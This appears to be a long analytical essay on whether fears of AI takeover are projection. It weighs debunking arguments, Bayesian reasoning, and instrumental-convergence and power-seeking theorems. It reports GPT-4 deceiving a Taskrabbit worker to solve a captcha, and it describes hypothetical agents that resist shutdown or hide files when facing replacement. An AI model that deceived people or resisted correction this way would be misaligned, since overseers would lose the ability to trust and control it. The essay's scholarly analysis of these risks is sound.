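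Dwarkesh, who is less dismissive of the risk than Pinker, also separates intelligence from power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he points out that physicists don't run the world, and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Companies currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks this kind of intelligence is not strongly correlated with power. He allows that a digital mind could have all of Trump's skills and drives. A reader replied that intelligence could still contribute a lot to power even if charisma and ambition matter too. If Dwarkesh is right, a takeover by a lone genius is less likely, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, which would also leave people with less control.

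### The mind-reading instinct

In the short blog post *Lemoine Syndrome*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that people read human motives into machines by instinct. Humans evolved a capacity for "mind-reading", he writes, and they misapply it when they fear that AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged. He thinks Nobel laureates are as prone to this as anyone else. He says AI doesn't feel, want or fear anything and is only following its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok".

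Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people instinctively read human motives into machines and that this can mislead them. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works best when the two are alike. Their example is old pulp magazine covers that show bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. An insect-like alien would have no reason to find a woman attractive. They guess that the illustrators put themselves in the alien's place but kept their own tastes.

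This is a believable account of how projection works, but Harnad gives no evidence that the laureates reached their views this way. His last phrase also weakens his case, because if an algorithm can run amok while following instructions, people have reason to fear it whether or not it has motives. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, followed its instructions exactly and bankrupted its owner.

### Hyperanthropomorphism

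In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao makes a more philosophical version of the charge. He objects to "special" fears that apply to AI and to no other technology, but not to ordinary fears about AI, such as those of misread X-rays, killer drones or disastrous trades by an algorithm. He thinks the special fears come from "hyperanthropomorphic projection", in which people attribute to machines "super" versions of traits they perceive in themselves, such as consciousness, intentionality and general intelligence, without a sound theory of what those traits are.

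Rao says people make this mistake when they see that a person can think two moves ahead in a game and a program can think thirty ahead, and conclude that intelligence is a quantity and that the program is on its way to superintelligence. He replies that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, and by this measure is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. He compares the reasoning to arguing that ghosts exist because some things, such as clouds, are less solid than others.

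He then sets two conditions for a special fear of AI to make sense. There must be something it is like to be the machine, as philosophers say there is something it is like to be a bat, and the machine's experience must be more deeply connected with reality than ours is. Rao doesn't rule out conscious computers. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job, and finds no decisive reason why the animal's experience would have to stop. But he denies that the AI systems people are building have any experience, so he concludes that the special fears are nonsense.

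The timetable is a good objection to measuring intelligence by counting moves. But a timetable stays the same when a flood closes the road, while a route-planning program finds another way to the station. People who fear a superintelligence have in mind a system like the route planner, which keeps finding new ways to reach a result when somebody blocks the old one. It could do that without experiencing anything, so the fear doesn't depend on a machine meeting Rao's first condition. His remark that Go is a closed world, with nothing beyond the board, is a better objection. A program that gets around every obstacle on a board may fail in a world of broken roads and suspicious officials. Whether it does is a question about its capabilities, which people can investigate without settling what it is like to be a computer.

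### The captcha story

In the Quanta essay, Amanda Gefter gives an example of a storyteller making an AI seem more human than the evidence allows. In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences about a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. According to Harari, it went to Taskrabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker helped. One host called the example terrifying.

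According to Quanta Magazine, Gefter checked this story against transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the organisation that ran the test, and calls Harari's version "wildly misleading". The researchers had steered GPT-4 towards Taskrabbit and helped it use the site, whereas Harari describes a machine that meets an obstacle and decides for itself to recruit a human. An audience that hears only his version will credit GPT-4 with initiative that came largely from the researchers.

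The correction doesn't change the fact that GPT-4 lied. In its 2023 account of the test, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, when asked to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It had a task, a truthful answer might have ended the task, and human writing is full of people making excuses, so it could lie without a will to survive or a taste for manipulation. Gefter is right that Harari's story encourages projection, but someone who read the transcripts without imagining any human motives could still worry about a system that deceives people when deception helps with its task.

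### Corporations and storytellers

Mark O'Connell's view that the AI apocalypse is a metaphor for capitalism has a well-known forerunner in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. He suggests that technologists find this plausible because their own companies already behave this way, pursuing growth regardless of what it destroys. Such companies lack what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He argues that when their founders imagine a superintelligence, they imagine capitalism without restraints.

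Chiang may be right about where the image comes from, but his comparison also gives a reason to doubt Pinker's argument. Corporations have no hormones or limbic system, yet many of them gather resources, resist being broken up and try to change the rules that limit them. If they can do this without inheriting an animal's drives, perhaps a machine can too. The comparison isn't decisive, because corporations consist of people who did evolve, and market competition eliminates firms that don't fight for their share. A supporter of Pinker could call that a kind of natural selection. But AI systems also compete for customers, and companies drop the ones that perform badly.

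Philip Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims had come from, and that most assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He describes a myth of super-smart men ("it's always men") whose inventions are so brilliant that nobody else can understand them, and dangerous for the same reason. When this myth is combined with the belief that technical progress is inevitable, he writes, "the narrative capture is complete". He thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

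Slow Boring's *It's not "bad marketing" from A.I. companies* replies that these warnings probably aren't advertising, because telling customers your product may kill them is a bad way to sell it. It adds that OpenAI's founders sincerely held these beliefs long before they released GPT-2, an early language model, and that the company's communications staff try to offer more appealing messages. Ball could accept all of this, since he suspects the industry of believing its own myth. The dates are harder for him to explain. Bostrom's book, which Ball himself mentions, came out in 2014, and Wiener published his warning in 1960. Today's AI companies therefore didn't invent the story, though they may have decided how often the public hears it. Ball also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers more freely.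 He would have had little reason to leave for that purpose if the industry wanted him to spread the story.

### The opposite mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people also make the reverse error of assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, which they call mechanomorphism. Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that it was ridiculous to think a computer would become world champion, because chess takes intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but still thought the machine's intelligence was inflexible, and he lost to it a year later.

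They think Kasparov expected a machine to play like a human with the creativity removed. Deep Blue had no intuition and no passion for chess, but it searched so many positions that it found the moves an inspired human would have found. So it was a mistake to infer that a machine without these human qualities couldn't do what humans do with them. Pinker's argument that machines lack the human drive for power is similar, because a machine without that drive could still do what power-hungry people do if it had some other reason to.

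Yudkowsky and Soares also reject bad arguments for their own conclusion. One is that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge, which assumes that they have human emotions. Another is that an AI will carry out its task until it wipes people out, never knowing that they wanted something else. They compare this AI to a runaway lawn mower and reject the argument because a system that predicts the world well would know exactly what its operators meant. Torres comes close to this error in writing that a paper clip machine "will simply do what it's told".

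This distinction also answers a separate objection from *Enlightenment Now*, where Pinker ridicules the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet stupid enough to cause havoc through a basic misunderstanding. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead that a superintelligence would understand what people want and not care, as a tax lawyer may know what Parliament intended and still look for a loophole.

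Avoiding both errors doesn't prove that their own prediction is right. They expect a new kind of entity that is indifferent to people and likely to kill them as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. Indifference is less of a human trait than hatred, but predicting it still means making a claim about what a system would care about. They acknowledge that this claim needs evidence from how engineers train AI and how AI behaves.

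### Hopeful projection

People can also read pleasant human traits into a machine. The Live Science essay warns against projection, but it also suggests that "a true intelligence" might see that its knowledge of the physical world is second-hand, from text, video and audio, and therefore "tread with caution".

His point about power stations doesn't depend on a human trait, since it holds for any agent that can't get electricity without people. The suggestion about caution does, because careful people often slow down when they reach the limits of their knowledge, but an agent can know the risks without avoiding them. Suppose a program has £1,000 and its only goal is to maximise its expected winnings. Someone offers it ten bets in a row, each with a 60 per cent chance of doubling its stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. The program will stake everything every time, because this raises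 its expected winnings by a fifth with each bet. Its chance of having any money after the tenth bet is about 0.6 per cent. The program can calculate this figure exactly, but it still bets because its goal gives no weight to avoiding ruin.

People also read human motives into machines when they assume that intelligence brings kindness or wisdom. An intelligent person who reads about suffering may be moved by it, but only because she already has some concern for others. Even Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines" borrows from human psychology, although he offers it as a neglected possibility, not a forecast. His claim that being smart is not the same as wanting something applies to good intentions too.

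*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a critic of the safety literature, makes both the hopeful and the fearful kind of projection. It states that a real AGI would be a person with a claim to property rights and freedom, and that confining it would be the most reliable way to create conflict. The hopeful projection is that a free AGI would be a collaborator, and the fearful one is that a captive AGI would fight back. The second is close to the story of the unpaid AI's revenge, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject even though it supports their conclusion. If an AGI would be a person in the full sense, neither is projection, but the post would have to establish that first.

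### Machines that learn from human writing

Language models learn from what people have written, so it is less safe to assume now than when Pinker first made his argument that AI will have little in common with the human mind. The writer Robert Wright, interviewed in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* (Mounk), argues that these systems are a lot like the human mind, although their makers never worked out how the mind operates. He also thinks training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. If so, the contrast between evolved humans and designed machines is weaker than Pinker's argument requires.

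Human motives could get into a language model through its training. Suppose a model has to continue thousands of stories in which a clerk learns that his boss plans to fire him. To do this well, it must learn what people in that position tend to do, such as pleading, looking for another job or hiding the files. If engineers later turn the model into an office agent and it reads an email about its own replacement, it may act as one of those clerks would. It could hide the files whether it has a motive or is only playing a part. An observer who expected this would be attributing a human trait to the model because of how it was trained, which is not projection.

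The same stories also contain clerks who hand over their files and wish their successors luck. Human writing is full of loyalty, guilt and restraint, and companies train their models further to encourage such traits. So the fact that models learn from people is not in itself a reason to fear them. A model's motives could be like ours in some ways and unlike them in others, and only evidence about actual systems can show which. Experiments and the AI incidents of 2026 are a better guide than any argument from evolution.

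A machine can also be safe without resembling people. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and maintains that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. A human-like AI, meanwhile, might be dangerous because it shares our ambition, so neither side of the debate can judge how dangerous an AI is just by how human it is.

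### The premise in dispute

Few people in this debate deny that natural selection gave humans a desire for power and survival. AI systems did arise differently, but that difference supports the argument less now that they learn from human writing. The main disagreement is over the unstated premise that only a process like natural selection would make a system seek power. If that premise is true, Pinker is right about any machine that hasn't absorbed human ambition from its training. But if power is useful for almost any goal, people can expect a capable agent to seek it without imagining the agent as human.

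## Whether the source of a fear says anything about its truth

People could be right to fear AI even if, as critics say, they fear it because it is strange, because they imagine it with human ambitions, or because they have seen too many films about killer robots. Similarly, a man with a phobia of dogs may be right that the dog in front of him is dangerous.

### Causes and reasons

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes the mistake as confusing causes with reasons. His example is a speculation that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is correct, refuting Marx still requires finding a flaw in the reasons he gave.

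The origin of a belief does sometimes matter, though. If a woman decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, and she should drop it once she remembers how she got it. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unsupported because of how people came to hold it. Kahane divides it into a causal premise, that some process explains the belief, and an epistemic premise, that this process doesn't track the truth. His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much, so a stranger can't learn anything about the son from her praise.

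The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that casts no doubt on relativity. Kahane therefore requires that nothing that tracks the truth also helped produce the belief. Jerry Kaplan's claim that films created the fear of extinction by AI may explain why a researcher first took an interest in the subject, but it doesn't explain away ten years that she then spent on arguments and experiments. A critic could answer that she was rationalising, and that her fear decided which arguments convinced her. To show this, the critic would have to find where the arguments are weaker than she thinks, which the appeal to films was supposed to make unnecessary.

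### A test with numbers

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) offer a more exact test in *Debunking Debunking*. They hold that a person's justification for a belief fails when she learns that the justification is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. In one of their examples, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, but then finds out that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got the A even if he were a bad student, so the grade is not evidence that he is a good one.

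In symbols, a justification J supports a belief P only if p(J|P) is greater than p(J|¬P). Here p(J|P) is the probability of J if P is true, and p(J|¬P) is its probability if P is false. To apply this to AI, let P be the claim that the danger is real and J the fact that people are afraid. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the danger once someone has taken the fear into account:

p(P|J) = p(J|P) × p(P) / [p(J|P) × p(P) + p(J|¬P) × p(¬P)]

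To illustrate the rule, suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 imaginary worlds, and people are afraid with 90 per cent probability whether or not it is real. They are then afraid in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 810 of the safe ones. A woman who learns that people in her world are afraid knows that she lives in one of these 900 worlds. Since 90 of them are dangerous, her estimate of the probability that the danger is real stays at 10 per cent.

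Now suppose people would be afraid with 90 per cent probability if the danger is real but only 60 per cent if it isn't. They are afraid in 90 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones, so the danger is real in about 14 per cent of the worlds where they are afraid. The fear is now weak evidence of danger, even though people would probably have been afraid without any danger.

Her estimate doesn't fall below 10 per cent in either case. Similarly, learning that Alice is generous gives Carlos no reason to think that Bob is a bad student, but learning that Bob had failed every other class would. Philosophers call the first kind of discovery an undercutting defeater and the second a rebutting defeater. Critics who trace fear of AI to psychology offer an undercutting defeater, but they often write as if they had shown that AI is safe.

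The calculation also assumes that 10 per cent was the right starting figure. If the woman reached it by studying how capable agents would behave, learning about other people's psychology gives her no reason to change it. But if she began at 2 per cent and rose to 10 only because everyone around her seemed frightened, she should return to 2 when she learns that they would have been frightened whether or not the danger was real.

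To show that the fear is no evidence of danger, critics have to show that people would be just as afraid if superintelligent AI were safe. Evidence that unfamiliarity adds to the fear is not enough to show this. The fear may also be better evidence in some groups than in others. Someone who has never used a computer might be equally afraid whether or not the danger is real, while an engineer who has watched a system deceive its users is reacting partly to what it did.

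Debunking most weakens the case for beliefs that rest on intuition alone, as Kahane points out about moral beliefs. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent because 1 per cent feels too low and 50 per cent too high. He has no other argument for his estimate, so he should care a good deal about where the feeling comes from. The same applies to a colleague who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent by intuition.

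### Suspect sources of calm

People also like to use debunking arguments against those who disagree with them. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often anyone can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to the other side. Calm about AI also has suspect sources. A company that sells AI to hospitals earns more if the hospitals feel safe, so its sales staff would be reassuring whether or not there was reason to worry.

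Habit can also affect how people feel about AI. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, but that talk of extinction died down after people began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Chatbots would be useful for these tasks whether or not a far more capable system would be dangerous. If habit had a 90 per cent chance of making people calm in either case, their calm would leave a 10 per cent estimate of the probability of danger unchanged, just as their fear did.

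Calm can be good evidence of safety when people don't stay calm so easily. If they would be afraid with 90 per cent probability when the danger is real and 60 per cent when it isn't, then out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 of them dangerous, they would stay calm in 10 of the dangerous worlds and 360 of the safe ones. A calm public would then cut the estimated probability of danger from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent. But this depends on people being calm because they have noticed something about AI.

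Scott Alexander makes a similar point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Critics of alarm say that people worry too much, but people also tend to ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. It takes evidence to decide which bias to correct for, and neither side can assume that the other's is worse.

### The record of failed predictions

Another argument against alarm relies on history. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor published in Palladium in April 2026, describes a century of popular predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. Landau-Taylor found no such fear during the Industrial Revolution and dates the first to the years after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7 per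 cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War by Landau-Taylor's estimate. Later generations feared cobalt bombs that would irradiate the planet, mass starvation in the 1970s, the exhaustion of metals, nuclear winter, and a climate too hot for human life.

Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that really would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that this could happen within a decade or two, and activists and film-makers drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. He thinks the step from "possible" to "soon" is the weak one, including in forecasts of superintelligence. He says the experts have graphs, but their forecasts rest on just a feeling that it is close. But he says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits,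 and that technology becomes more destructive over time.

The record is a good reason to distrust vivid scenarios set in the near future. It is weaker evidence about whether the underlying danger is real. Some of the predictions failed partly because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself notes that most wealthy countries required pollution controls in the 1970s and that industry replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Other predictions were about the effects of a nuclear war, and no such war has happened. He also admits that the public usually loses interest without anyone refuting the core argument, so a fear's fading doesn't show that it was mistaken.

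The choice of examples matters too. Alexander complains that people keep citing an old scare that came to nothing, such as one about coffee, as if it showed that AI will be harmless. He replies that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. A critic who looks for a failed prophecy will find one whether or not most prophecies fail, so the example fails Bourget and Mendelovici's test. Landau-Taylor's long list is better evidence than a single anecdote, but it consists of famous predictions of doom and leaves out the dangers that too few people predicted.

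Even a reliable rule can be useless. *Rock is Strong*, by the blogger thezvi, repeats Alexander's story of a night guard at a pillow shop who has learned to assume that every noise is the wind. If robbers come once in ten years, a guard who never gets up to check is right on 3,649 nights out of 3,650, but he misses the robbery he was hired to stop.

A common reply to the whole argument is that nobody survives to record a correct prediction of extinction. If civilisations on 1,000 planets each developed five dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 590 civilisations would survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation could truthfully report that all five prophecies of extinction had failed, as could historians on a planet where the technologies were harmless.

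This weakens the argument from history without quite destroying it. If we add 1,000 planets where the technologies are harmless, all of which survive, then 1,590 planets have living historians, and the technologies are harmless on 63 per cent of them. A historian who started with even odds could then raise her confidence that the technologies are harmless from 50 to 63 per cent. This assumes she can treat her planet as a random pick from the survivors, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate.

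The reply also covers only extinction. Famine in the 1970s or the ruin of Europe would have left plenty of witnesses, so those failed predictions count fully against the people who made them. They suggest that a society worried about its technology will often predict catastrophe when none is coming. In the example with 1,000 worlds, this is a reason to raise the 60 per cent towards 90. That makes the alarm weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect arguments that don't rely on the alarm.

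### Cowen's case for agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen also argues from history, but he emphasizes how little people foresaw. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring. Printing helped cause the scientific revolution, and it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility.

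Cowen also has an explanation for why other people are gloomier. He thinks it is easier to describe the end of the world than how a transformed world would fit together, so people who argue about the future at length become more pessimistic as they go. (Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, similarly complains that each link in a chain of hypotheticals compounds our ignorance.) Cowen's explanation is a debunking argument, because it implies that these people would become pessimistic whether or not the danger was real. If he is right, their pessimism is poor evidence of danger, though it isn't evidence of safety either.

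Cowen supports research on alignment and has funded some of it. But he thinks society should "take the plunge" with AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that a country that refused AI would still go through the upheaval and might get nothing in return.

Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing him of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax.

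Alexander considers whether Cowen might be relying on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have ended in disaster. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0 per cent. But Alexander can also count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species evolved from an earlier human ancestor and wiped it out, which gives a base rate of about 100 per cent. His history of human evolution is very rough, but a better one wouldn't settle whether AI is more like past inventions or a successor species.

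In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*, Cowen called the reply a "gross misrepresentation". He said that Alexander had overlooked his main point that AI is coming anyway, and had ignored competition with China, reasoning from history, and Knightian uncertainty. The first complaint is fair, because Cowen's post argues from the lack of a safe alternative as well as from ignorance. But whether anyone can stop AI is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Cowen himself raises the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. If the plane has already taken off, the passengers are no safer, but they have a good reason to look for ways to protect themselves.

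### Whether ignorance supplies odds

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of many thousands of houses, but no such records exist for superintelligence. If AI belongs in this category, Alexander's 33 per cent is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows.

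One way to assign a probability without evidence is to list the possible outcomes and give them equal odds, but the result depends on the list. Someone who lists "people survive" and "people die out" gets 50 per cent for extinction. If she divides survival into prosperity, poverty and life as the machines' pets, the probability of extinction falls to 25 per cent. If she instead divides extinction into plague, famine and attack by drones, it rises to 75 per cent. Her estimate changes even though she has learned nothing about AI. Alexander makes this point with his alien starship, whose crew might be scientists, missionaries, long dead, or short of uranium. Anyone who invents enough such stories can get the probability that the aliens kill everyone below 1 per cent.

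Alexander's own rule has the same problem. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. If nobody has any idea what colour a marble under a cup is, this rule gives it a 50 per cent chance of being red, 50 per cent of being blue and 50 per cent of being green, which adds up to 150 per cent.

This supports Cowen's view that we can't derive a probability from ignorance. But then he can't call extinction unlikely, or predict, as he does in the same post, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

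Cowen has a stronger argument when he says that specific scenarios are unlikely. The chance that a particular company's AI releases a particular virus in March 2031 is tiny. But extinction by AI includes every scenario in which AI leaves everyone dead. Three hundred mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, add up to 30 per cent. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is negligible. To tell which is closer to the truth, people need to know something about what a very capable system would tend to do.

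## Predicting a superintelligence from its goals

People often predict what someone will do from what that person is trying to achieve. A woman who knows that her neighbour plans to catch a nine o'clock train can be fairly sure he will leave home before then, even if she knows nothing about his nerves and muscles. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict from what the system was built to do. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves, though nobody could predict its next move by tracing the currents in the computer's chips.

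Some critics doubt that the method works on machines, which may not want anything. The essay in The Hinternet insists that wanting matters for prediction. Its writer complains that AI "enthusiasts" such as Yudkowsky and Soares have retreated from predicting machines with malign intentions to calling it irrelevant whether machines have intentions at all. The writer also wants to know whether AI, in Descartes's words, "wills, refuses, and also imagines and senses".

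Dennett applied the stance even to a thermostat. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour. One can reject this as an account of the mind and still use the method. Refusing matters to a forecaster because a machine that refuses an order behaves differently from one that obeys. Imagining and sensing matter only if they change what the machine does. The method fails on some systems, though. A language model that plays a pirate for one user and a tax adviser for the next may have no goal that lasts between conversations. If it has none, predictions that assume one would be wrong even if the model were conscious.

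A more basic problem is that nobody knows what a future superintelligence's goal will be. The woman could predict her neighbour's behaviour because she knew about his train.

### Predictions that don't depend on the goal

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, we can't predict a system's final goals, meaning the things it values for their own sake, from how intelligent it is, because it could have almost any final goal. Russell's example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* is a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 however well it learns to drive.

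But some means are useful for many ends, so we may be able to predict the means without knowing the end. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online introduction to the idea, describes an imaginary traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can't tell whether aliens were making cars or computers, but would still guess that somebody built them for a purpose.

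Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom's list of shared intermediate goals includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of these are ways of gaining or keeping power. Russell's best-known example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

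The argument about the robot has three premises:

1. The robot has a goal, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It understands that it can do nothing more for the goal once somebody switches it off.
3. It has a way to prevent this that costs the goal less than being off would.

The robot will therefore prevent it. The argument doesn't depend on fear of death, pride or a wish to dominate, so a critic can't refute it by pointing out that machines have no such feelings. This answers Pinker's charge of projection, provided the premises are true of some real machine. The argument also contradicts the assumption that only a process like natural selection would make a system seek power.

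Russell makes this reply to Pinker and to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that AIs have no reason to develop "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless people build them in. Russell answers that a machine will have such "emotions" anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective people give it. He is right that self-preservation can be a subgoal, but the coffee robot has no use for jealousy, and anyone who expects it to be jealous is projecting. He also says that a superintelligence will already have taken steps to prevent people from switching it off. That doesn't follow if the steps would interfere too much with its goal.

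Philosophers used this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of John Rawls, who based a theory of justice on the idea that people with very different aims would all want certain "primary goods". On one common reading, Kant argued that people have a reason to help each other because everyone, whatever their goals, sometimes needs help. Bostrom reaches a much grimmer conclusion than these hopeful ones, partly because he is writing about a superintelligence, which might not need help from others as the people in Kant's argument do.

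### A theorem about most goals

The coffee robot is one example with one goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something about most goals. They argued that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the situations that agents face, though they knew that some researchers attributed the worry about power-seeking to anthropomorphism.

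Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in one end state for good, or continue, which lets it choose any of three other end states and stay there. It cares only about the end state. We don't know its goal, so we treat the value it places on each state as an independent random draw from the same distribution. Each of the four states is then equally likely to be the one it values most, so continuing is best in three cases out of four.

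Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so continuing is best in the other 18. With 1,000 other states instead of three, continuing would be best in 1,000 of every 1,001 assignments.

Turner and colleagues count in much the same way. They start with a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. They then shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and compare how many of the shuffled versions make one action better than another. For an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, they prove that if it could settle in at least one state other than a given one, at least as many versions make it better to end up elsewhere as make it better to end up in that state. In Pac-Man, for example,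 dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of scoring the game therefore reward staying alive more than dying, although few of them resemble the real score.

They also define power. Roughly, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

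Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front converts a total into an amount per step.

Suppose the values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of a single draw. The state that the agent enters by continuing has a power of 3/4, because the agent can then pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. So an agent that continues gains power in this sense, which doesn't require control over anyone else.

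### What training does to the odds

The three-in-four result depends on treating the agent's values as independent draws from the same distribution, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Suppose training makes nine in ten agents value shutdown above everything else when people ask for it, and the tenth agent's values are still random. Continuing is then best in only 7.5 per cent of cases. Training could also make continuing best every time, if engineers reward an agent only for finishing its task and shutting down always leaves the task unfinished.

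Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rewards it assigns won't be arbitrary, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem also covers only optimal agents, which always choose the best available plan, and real systems rarely do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choices change when somebody changes their settings. It predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power under most reward functions, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. The prediction doesn't cover a system that learned to pursue something else.

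Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more generally that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most of the shuffled versions will favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

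Thorstad is right that the theorem can't predict the behaviour of an agent with a decent upbringing, but AI systems may not get the equivalent of one. As Tarsney describes the worry, if most goals would lead an agent to seek power, its makers have to remove that default tendency, and they may find it hard to be sure before deployment that they have succeeded. He says it is currently unclear whether this will be hard. A theorem about random goals can show what tendency training may have to overcome, but it can't predict how often training will fail.

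The result also depends on how we divide up the possible states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine end states, which replace the one for shutdown in the small case. The agent's favourite end state is then in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, so continuing is best in only a quarter of cases. If this reasoning is sound, engineers can make an agent safe by adding enough harmless states of this kind.

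The obvious reply is that no sensible agent would care which sheep it counts, so the nine states amount to one. Thorstad finds this reply attractive, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states. To count the nine dreams as one state while still counting the three other states separately, we have to assume something about which differences an agent is likely to care about. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is about the agent's goals, and the counting was supposed to work without assumptions about goals.

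### Useful to have or worth pursuing

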